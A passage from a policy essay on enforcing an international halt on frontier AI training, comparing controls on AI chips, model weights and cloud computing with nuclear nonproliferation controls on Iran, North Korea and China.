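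The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups of countries. Kemp counts countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries and never built a bomb. Albright and colleagues count countries that wanted weapons, many of which were poorer and in a hurry. A government that could make its own parts may also buy them to save time. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of Kemp's twenty states built their enrichment plants without outside help, and that several of the others could have done so.

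Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. As Jenkins summarises him, they force a state to develop the technology itself, to spend time finding and fixing faults, and often to settle for poorer machines. Nobody can say exactly how many years the controls delayed Iran, because we can't observe the programme it would have run with free access to suppliers. But nineteen years passed between Iran's first purchase of centrifuge designs in 1987 and its first announcement that it had enriched uranium in 2006. Export controls account for some of that time, along with bad parts, mismanagement and Iran's own hesitations.

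If Kemp is right, the nuclear chokepoint was weaker than it looks from the small number of nuclear states. Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, so controls on equipment had to stop only the few that wanted one. An AI chokepoint may have to stop many more, because a frontier model could bring its owner money as well as power.

### How companies make an AI chip

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia designs more than any other. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to others, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. A design is a computer file, so this first step in making a chip depends more on skilled engineers and software than on any machine a government could hold at a port.

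The next step is fabrication, in which a factory prints billions of tiny switches, called transistors, onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Samsung and Intel are well behind. The four American designers used only about 12% of the advanced processor supply in 2025, and phones and ordinary computers took most of the rest. A coalition that wanted to stop AI chips would have to check the output of factories that mainly make chips for other uses.

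AI processors need data delivered quickly, so each one needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their shares in 2026 are about 50%, 28% and 22%, according to AGI Track's *Compute Substrate*, an unsigned web page whose figures are best read as rough. By the end of 2025, memory had grown to about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and all three makers had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

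TSMC then joins the processor and the memory through advanced packaging, mounting them side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC could package perhaps 15,000 wafers a month this way at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. It aims for 140,000 by the end of 2026. Nvidia has reserved about half of the year's output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, and the other large American designers compete for much of the rest.

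The scarcest machines that TSMC and the memory makers need are for lithography, which prints the circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of commercial EUV machines. Each contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, as Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. An older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light of 193 nanometres. In its best form, immersion DUV, a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. ASML also has an estimated 98.7% of that market.

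Japan has no company as dominant as ASML, but its firms supply many materials and parts. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), another unsigned page, puts Japan's share of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, above 90%. Whatever the exact figure, a country with an ASML machine still could not print chips without photoresist.

This arrangement makes the supply chain unusually hard to copy, because an outsider that mastered only four of these five steps still could not make a competitive AI chip.

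### How much of the chain China has replaced

China is the best test of whether anyone can build a second chip supply chain. The United States cut the electronics company Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and restricted sales to China's whole advanced chip industry in 2022. China has more money, engineers and factories than any likely third party, and it has made replacing foreign chips a national priority.

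It has got furthest in design. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chips was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to the market researcher IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year before (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026).

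Those numbers make Chinese chips look like better substitutes for Nvidia's than they are, because customers were not choosing freely between the two. Washington barred Nvidia from selling its best products, and when President Trump later allowed sales of one strong chip, the H200, Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese. Chinese suppliers now have more than half of the home market, but Nvidia still leads in training frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei expects its next AI processor in early 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

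China is further behind in fabrication. Its leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has no EUV machines. It prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, and each extra exposure adds a risk of misalignment that ruins the chip. SMIC made the most advanced Chinese chip of late 2025, a phone processor for Huawei. Lee (2026) reports in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that analysts at SemiAnalysis judged it about as fast as the chip in a three-year-old top Android phone.

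SMIC also made that chip on Dutch machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) points out that all of China's advanced chips are made on ASML equipment already installed there. A bill before the US Congress in 2026, the MATCH Act, would ban servicing those machines and new sales of immersion DUV machines, and would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Chinese factories have been preparing for such a ban by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

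China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to Potkin (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The manufacturer, a state-owned Shanghai company called Aishengna, planned to make about five that year and twenty the next, while ASML installs about 130. The Financial Times compared an earlier version of the design to an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production, so for now foreign export controls could stop production of the Chinese machines too.

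EUV is harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light, but as of August 2026 there was no report that it had printed a wafer. ASML's production machines have light sources of about 600 watts, while a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt source in October 2026, which it said was 90% Chinese-made, and that the source was still three to five years from mass production.

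China also has a gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its main memory maker, CXMT, is developing HBM, but industry observers doubt it can mass-produce even the older HBM3 and HBM3E types within two or three years, according to Park's report for the South Korean outlet iNews24, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026).

Chinese companies have done better with less advanced equipment. They supplied 35% of the machinery that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was over 40% for machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films, but only 18% for lithography machines, mostly for older kinds of chip. In March 2026 the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip firms described the country's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak", even though China was the world's largest buyer of such machines. The lithography figures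 support that description, although the executives were asking for state money and so had a reason to emphasize the industry's weakness.

### Why a small state would find chips harder than bombs

| Test | Fissile material, for Iran or North Korea | AI chips, for a small state | AI chips, for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the project need it? | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | Yes, for any large training run | Yes, for any large training run |
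| Do only a few supply it? | Almost nobody sells it, but many firms make useful parts | Yes, with one to three firms at the hardest steps | Yes abroad, but Chinese firms now meet over half of home demand |
| Can the target make it? | Yes, after years of work | No | Partly, with imported machines |
| Is there a substitute? | No | Older chips, in larger numbers | Older chips and weaker Chinese ones |

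Enriching uranium at home is far easier than making advanced chips at home. Kemp's centrifuge plant would cost about $20 million. China spent $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, about 2,500 times as much, and still cannot make the best chips. Iran and North Korea both learned to enrich uranium, but neither could plausibly copy a chip supply chain that China has so far failed to copy. Nor could France or the United Arab Emirates, though both are rich enough to buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

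A small state could not hide an attempt to build a frontier AI chip factory either. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody can secretly build one today because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Kemp, by contrast, thought a small enrichment plant would be enormously difficult to detect.

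The history of Iran and North Korea makes controls look weaker than they would be against AI. Both countries got around controls on fissile material by learning to make the equipment that produces it, whereas a small third party has little prospect of making its own chips. But it may already own some chips or be able to rent them abroad.

### Which countries have to be inside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. It names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries that would have to join. South Korea and Japan would also have to join because they supply memory, materials and parts.

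Taiwan's absence would do the most damage, because TSMC could go on selling finished processors to anyone and the embargo would fail at once. If the Netherlands stayed out, a third party could buy lithography machines but would still need years to build a factory around them and learn to run it. If South Korea stayed out, the third party could get memory but would have no good processors to attach it to. Because the suppliers also depend on one another, the other members would have considerable influence over one that hesitated. TSMC, for example, cannot expand without ASML's machines, and SK Hynix needs them too.

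Taiwan's political status would complicate a chip agreement, as it has complicated nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China claims it as a province, so China would resist any treaty that Taiwan signed as an equal. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that avoids the question of its status, and a chip agreement would need something similar.

China has to be part of the agreement because it is the only country trying to build the whole chip supply chain for itself. Otherwise, it could in time supply everyone the coalition refused. But joining would require China to limit its new factories and decline to sell to outsiders, giving up much of the benefit of a programme it started because the United States had used these chokepoints against it.

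American chip controls on China are making it harder to embargo other countries later. Each tightening gives Beijing another reason to finish its own supply chain, and a complete Chinese chain would weaken any embargo that China didn't join. The controls may still be worthwhile to slow China down, but Washington can't keep them in place indefinitely and also count on China's help in restricting others.

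### New chips and the chips already installed

An embargo stops new chips from reaching a country but does not remove the chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these as separate problems. Controlling new chips seems manageable to them because so few factories make AI chips that inspectors could follow each one from the production line to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production. They consider only technical feasibility and leave aside law, money and national pride, which would surely cause most of the difficulty.

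About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, by one count. Governments would learn about most of them from declarations, but some have unknown owners and others have been smuggled across borders. A third party could therefore already have a large supply of chips when the agreement took effect.

A well-run project with a thousand Nvidia H100s could reach the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 29 days. An H100, a leading chip of 2023, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run project gets perhaps 40% of that. A thousand H100s would be one in every 20,000 of the world's AI chips, if all were as good as an H100.

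The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that outsiders' stocks would shrink, because chips "break down with use and become obsolete with age". It gives no failure rate, and the speed of the decline depends heavily on that rate. If a country starts with 100,000 H100s and cannot replace any that fail, about 60,000 still work after ten years at a 5% annual failure rate, about 35,000 at 10%, and about 11,000 at 20%, which would be a very poor record. Even 11,000 chips could pass the limit in less than three days. The stock would take about 21 years to fall to a thousand chips at 20% a year, and about 44 years at 10%. The owner could also leave some chips switched off as spares.

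Chip obsolescence would help the coalition less than it seems. Companies retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity, and they would lose customers to rivals if they kept the old ones. A government that wanted one forbidden model could pay the larger electricity bill. An old chip also performs as many operations as it did when new, so a limit set at a fixed number of operations stays within reach. If the agreement slowed chip development among its members, old chips would also become obsolete more slowly.

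Fissile material is worse for an enforcer in this respect, since it hardly decays. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer. Under a chip embargo, the target's stock does at least slowly decline. But a bomb uses up its plutonium, while the same thousand chips can train one model after another.

The wearing-out argument applies best to an outsider that wants to keep up with the frontier. Such a project needs new and larger clusters every year or two, so an embargo would quickly leave it behind. The coalition could not wait for the hardware to fail if an outsider had tens of thousands of good chips and a modest aim. It would have to persuade the owner to register the chips, or find the chips and shut them down.

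Buyers also stock up when they expect a ban. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, as new American controls were closing that market. An international agreement would take years to negotiate in public, and any government that meant to stay out could stockpile hardware during that time.

### Whether the chokepoint is temporary

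Centrifuge controls are a discouraging precedent for chip controls. American officials tried to restrict centrifuge technology in 1960, but by Kemp's account the barrier to obtaining it had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. Critics of chip controls expect the same to happen faster with chips, because China is already trying to replace every part of the supply chain.

Estimates of when China will have EUV vary widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. The Chinese government wants its prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when China will produce machines on a commercial scale, and arrive at the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. A month after they published, China was reported to be mass-producing immersion DUV machines,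 at a rate of five a year. This small output hardly refutes the forecast, but may mean its dates are somewhat too late. China may also move faster than ASML did, because ASML was inventing a technology that nobody had shown to work, while Chinese engineers know that it works and can study ASML's products. If AI speeds up engineering, forecasts based on past human effort will be too late.

Even the early dates give the coalition a few years to act, but some of its tools may not be ready in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that would count their own operations or block forbidden work. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. If China is making its own advanced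 chips in quantity by 2030, the controlled chips will come too late to be the only ones on the market, though there is time if Low and colleagues are right. Simpler measures, such as refusing sales and inspecting TSMC's factories, need no new technology and could start as soon as governments agreed.

If China joined the agreement and kept to it, its progress in chipmaking would not give small outsiders such as Iran or France a new supplier. The chokepoint would then last until a country could make good enough chips without foreign help, and no small country is close to that.

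Kemp found that controls failed because the bomb stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. The AI frontier has kept moving, which favours the country with the best factories, but a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is fixed, like the bomb. Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip was made without an EUV machine. At the same 40% efficiency, ten thousand V100s could reach the limit in about 23 days. They did need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a country starting from nothing would still struggle for a long time to make them. But it would only have to match the factories of 2017, which more countries will be able to do each year.

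Better training methods would further reduce the number of chips needed, and if a coalition lowered its limit in response, even older chips would fall within the forbidden range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret chip factories would become feasible if the computing needed for a violation fell far enough, and they suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. They expect inspections to fail first against hidden data centres, which would be smaller and harder to find than any factory.

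## Inputs that can be copied or rented: model weights, methods and cloud computing

Anyone can copy a bomb design too, but building the bomb still requires fissile material. Libya bought a design from A. Q. Khan's network but had no highly enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that one bomb takes enough of it to contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A copied AI model is ready to use because someone else has already trained it, and it runs on chips that companies, universities and governments in most of the world already own.

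A third party can get around a chip embargo by obtaining a trained model, using methods that need fewer chips, or renting chips in a country that still has them.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The easiest way to get a strong model is to download one. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each such model's lag as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

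Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led by 368 points to 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such lags are not new. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days on its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

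Other measurements put open models further back. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by four months on average since January. In October it put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Raschka points out that AI companies may also have had stronger models in private before they released them. Three to ten months is a fair range for the lag behind the best released models in late 2026.

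Even ten months is much shorter than the nineteen years Iran needed to get from centrifuge designs to enriched uranium. In December 2026, a government that has never trained a model can download one that, by Raschka's measure, matches the best public model of early September.

Many universities could afford the hardware to run such a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Compressed to half a byte per weight, which is common practice, the file takes up 1.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 19 H100 chips, so one working copy would need about three ordinary eight-chip servers. Smaller models need much less. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year.

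Published weights also give a project a head start on training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by continuing to train Kimi K3, which it had released in July. Any developer with enough chips could do the same with K3's published weights. A limit that counted only the project's own operations would leave out the computing used to train the original model. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None of them can independently check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by further training, or fine-tuning, an existing model.

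### Stolen weights

If an agreement banned open releases, a third party could try to steal a closed model. The theft might be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back.

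Meta had given those weights to many outsiders, and a company can guard a closed model far better. The size of the file helps. At two bytes a weight, a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up six terabytes. If the company limited outgoing data from the computers that held it to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 69 days to send out the whole file. The limit wouldn't stop an employee with physical access to the drives.

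Khan's theft from Urenco gave Pakistan plans for an enrichment plant that it still had to build, but someone who stole model weights would have a finished model. A halt would also make the theft more worthwhile. While companies are racing, a stolen model falls behind within months. If the members stopped at the frontier, their best unreleased models would remain the best in the world for as long as the halt lasted, and a single theft could let an outsider catch up.

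American export law has moved away from controlling model weights. The Biden administration created an export classification for certain model weights in January 2025, as part of a wider rule on AI exports. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026 in a document that also tightened the controls on chips.

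### Better methods and the falling need for chips

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They improve the design of the model, choose better training data, or waste fewer operations. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves at regular intervals, then

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is the computing needed today, t is the time that has passed, and h is the halving time. With h at eight months, four years contain six halvings, so the need falls 64-fold. A developer who needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000.

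The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They compared more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests, and estimated how much less computing later models needed for equal accuracy. Their range was about five to fourteen months. Over four years, the computing needed would fall nearly 800-fold at the fast end of that range and 11-fold at the slow end. The estimate predates most of the recent gains from training models to reason through problems, so it may now be too high or too low.

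Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and scores about 126 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, little more than a quarter as many, and scores 148. If the two models were equally capable, the computing needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen 3.6-fold in 34 months, halving about every 19 months. The true halving time must be shorter because Kimi K2.5 is much better than GPT-4, but these two models aren't enough to estimate how much shorter.

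Other pairs of models in the same table are misleading. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed for a given score halves every month. More likely, the two companies spent their compute differently, and a later developer can also learn from an earlier one's results. Eight months is a reasonable central guess for the halving time, but treaty planners should not treat it as a measured constant.

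Even so, it is a serious problem for a fixed limit on training compute. Training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 times MIRI's proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the operations needed to match a model halve every eight months, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit after about 20 months, and with only 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations after four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that members could leave undeclared, could perform that many in about 164 days at 40% efficiency. They would not have enough memory to train a model as large as Kimi K2.5, so the project would also need a more compact design.

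Developers are already looking for such designs. Z.AI, another Chinese company, released a model with 750 billion weights in November 2026 and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. This is the company's own claim, but it is the kind of saving the formula describes. Nothing comparable has happened with bombs. Skilled designers can use less fissile material than beginners, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows where the minimum is for AI.

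### Renting chips in another country

A project without chips can rent them by the hour over the internet. In late November 2026, renting an Nvidia B300, a more recent chip than the H100, cost $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A B300 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at that price and 40% efficiency, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost a little over $2 million.

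For years American regulators did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this advice in 2009 and again in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

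A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that opening. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from avoiding the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A seller or owner now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

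According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies anywhere in the world and also covers chips that change hands or use after the original sale. Operators have to add up the computing power at sites they run as one network. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on. The rule makes an exception for American companies.

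Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which at 40% efficiency could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 38 days. This threshold may hold back a Chinese company competing at the frontier, but it is too high to enforce a limit like MIRI's. The rule also leaves out most possible third parties, so a French company, for example, can still rent as many chips in Singapore as it can pay for.

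Designers of AI agreements have mostly overlooked rented chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that only MIRI's would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

The best early evidence of what losing rented chips would do comes from a Business Times report on Moonshot. People familiar with the company said it releases a major model about every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This was a forecast from unnamed people a week after the rule began, so the actual effect may be quite different. Moonshot could also fall back on Chinese-made chips. A company in a country without its own chip industry would not have that option, and the same cut-off might end its training altogether.

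Renting is the easiest way around an embargo for the great powers to block. The data centre's owner is usually a known business with a building, a power contract and a list of customers. If it ends a contract, the customer loses access to the chips at once, whereas a country that has bought chips keeps them. Ansari thinks cloud companies could soon check their large customers' identity and purpose much as banks do, but warns that a customer could split its work among several providers. The members would also have to keep every country with many chips from renting to outsiders, because a government that stayed out and owned 100,000 chips could rent them to everyone else.

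### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer can do it through an ordinary paid account, without seeing the other model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic try to detect and block it. According to one of The Business Times' sources, those efforts are part of the reason Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

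Companies can slow distillation from closed models, at least for now, but they cannot prevent distillation from open-weight models, because the third party runs both the original model and the one it is training on its own machines. Distillation mainly passes on what the original model can already do. It helps a third party catch up with the best models if those have stopped improving, but does much less to help it surpass them.

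### Which replies survive a long halt

Supporters of a halt can answer that downloading and running a very good model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not advance the frontier. The MIRI plan can tolerate such downloads because it allows the use of existing models. But this answer does not help a government worried about what present models can do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release.

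The answer also gets weaker as AI systems take over research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A third party with few experts could then run many copies of a downloaded model to develop a better one. Its progress would depend on how many chips it had for experiments, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage would slow it down.

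For now, large training runs need large clusters. A thousand H100s would take about 168 days to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. They would take more than five years to repeat that of GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released in August 2025, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is right. Small experiments cannot fully replace large ones. Scher cites engineers who say that many ideas do well in small tests but disappoint at scale, and research showing that the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the size of the training run.

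This protection would weaken if research continued at its recent pace. If the computing needed to match GPT-5 halved every eight months, it would fall to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in four years, and the same thousand chips could finish in a month. A two-year halt could rely mainly on the shortage of chips, but a ten-year halt could do so only if it also slowed the research.

It probably would slow it. Leading companies would stop publishing frontier methods, investors would leave, and many researchers would not risk prison. As an informal guess, Scher puts the effort that would remain at 1–10% of its earlier level. If the halving time lengthened in proportion, the effect would be large:

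| Research effort | Halving time | Fall in computing needed after 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 8 months | 64-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| One tenth | 80 months | 1.5-fold | 2.8-fold |
| One hundredth | 800 months | 1.04-fold | 1.1-fold |

If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, a tenth of the effort would mean that a model as good as Kimi K2.5 could be trained within the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after about 17 years instead of 20 months. This probably overstates how much the halt would slow progress. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine tenths of them would reduce progress by less than nine tenths. Copied models could replace some of the people who left. The remaining effort would also be concentrated in the countries that had stayed outside the agreement, where its control is weakest.

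Of these replies, only slower research could keep working through a long halt, and developers will need large clusters only as long as research stays slow. Scher therefore wants an agreement to restrict research as well as chips. The research limits would be difficult to enforce because, by Scher's account, developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to watch or hire many of them.

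The Iran sanctions included a small restriction on knowledge, a ban on teaching Iranians subjects useful to the nuclear programme, which did not restrict anyone else. A long AI halt would have to stop the work itself, in the members' own universities and companies as well as abroad.

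## Detecting a forbidden project and judging its progress

A supplier can refuse to sell chips without knowing what the buyer wants them for, but sanctions, sabotage and air strikes need a target. The great powers would have to find a suspicious site, work out what its owner was using it for, and judge how close the project was to finishing. With nuclear programmes, governments have often managed one of these tasks and failed at another.

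Some third parties would not hide their projects. A government that never joined the agreement would not break its own laws by training a large model, and a company like Mistral wants customers to know what it is building. Secrecy becomes likely once a project's owner expects sabotage or air strikes, which is also when the great powers would most need good information.

### How the hidden enrichment plants came to light

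Iran had centrifuge designs for fifteen years before the public learned of a centrifuge plant there. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, described the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence agencies probably knew something about it already. When IAEA inspectors got in the following February, they found about 160 finished centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls big enough for about 50,000.

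Iran answered that its inspection agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had none yet. It had more trouble explaining Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. For months Iran refused to let inspectors take samples there, and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors swabbed the rooms in August 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

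Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments already knew. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced it publicly. Their intelligence agencies had been following the site for some years. Fordow had no working centrifuges then and did not start enriching uranium until late 2011.

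North Korea hid its enrichment more successfully. In October 2002 American officials accused it of having an enrichment programme, but by 2007 they had only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. IAEA inspectors worked at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, until April 2009. In November 2010 the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a new hall there that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker doubted that they could have installed so many so quickly without practising somewhere else.

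That other place may have been Kangson, near Pyongyang, which outside researchers publicly identified only in 2018, some fifteen years after construction began. Even then they disagreed about whether it enriched uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, argued in 2020 that it looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. The IAEA now treats it as an enrichment plant.

Most of this information came from people, whether informants, spies or the North Koreans themselves. Satellites had photographed the sites, but somebody had to know which buildings mattered. Timing also mattered a great deal. Natanz and Fordow became public before either had enriched any uranium, which gave diplomats years to work with, whereas North Korea had already tested two bombs when Hecker saw its centrifuges. Nobody can say how typical these cases are, because plants that were never found are missing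 from the record.

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than nuclear plants. An underground explosion produces a different mixture of seismic waves from an earthquake, because it pushes rock outwards in all directions while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was tiny for a nuclear weapon, with a force of less than a thousand tons of TNT, but more than twenty stations in the international test-monitoring network recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the test.

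But a nuclear test comes too late for anyone who wanted to prevent the bomb, and a country can build bombs without testing them. South Africa assembled six and never tested any. The world learned of them for certain in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that his government had dismantled them. A successful training run produces no seismic waves or radioactive gas, so the owner of an AI project, like South Africa's government, decides when outsiders find out.

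### Known buildings and missing uranium

In 2026 the IAEA had lost access to much of what it wanted to see in both countries, with different results.

North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009, yet outsiders tracked its newest enrichment plant almost from the start of construction. Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that work began at Yongbyon in December 2024 on a building similar in size and design to the country's two known enrichment plants. BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the IAEA had concluded from the building's external features that it meant a significant expansion of enrichment capacity.

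In June, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a plant, without saying where it was. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during the construction of a new building at Yongbyon, and concluded that this was the plant. It also worked out from the photographs that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or chains of centrifuges (Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)). The agency saw signs that an annex at Kangson had been operating since January as well.

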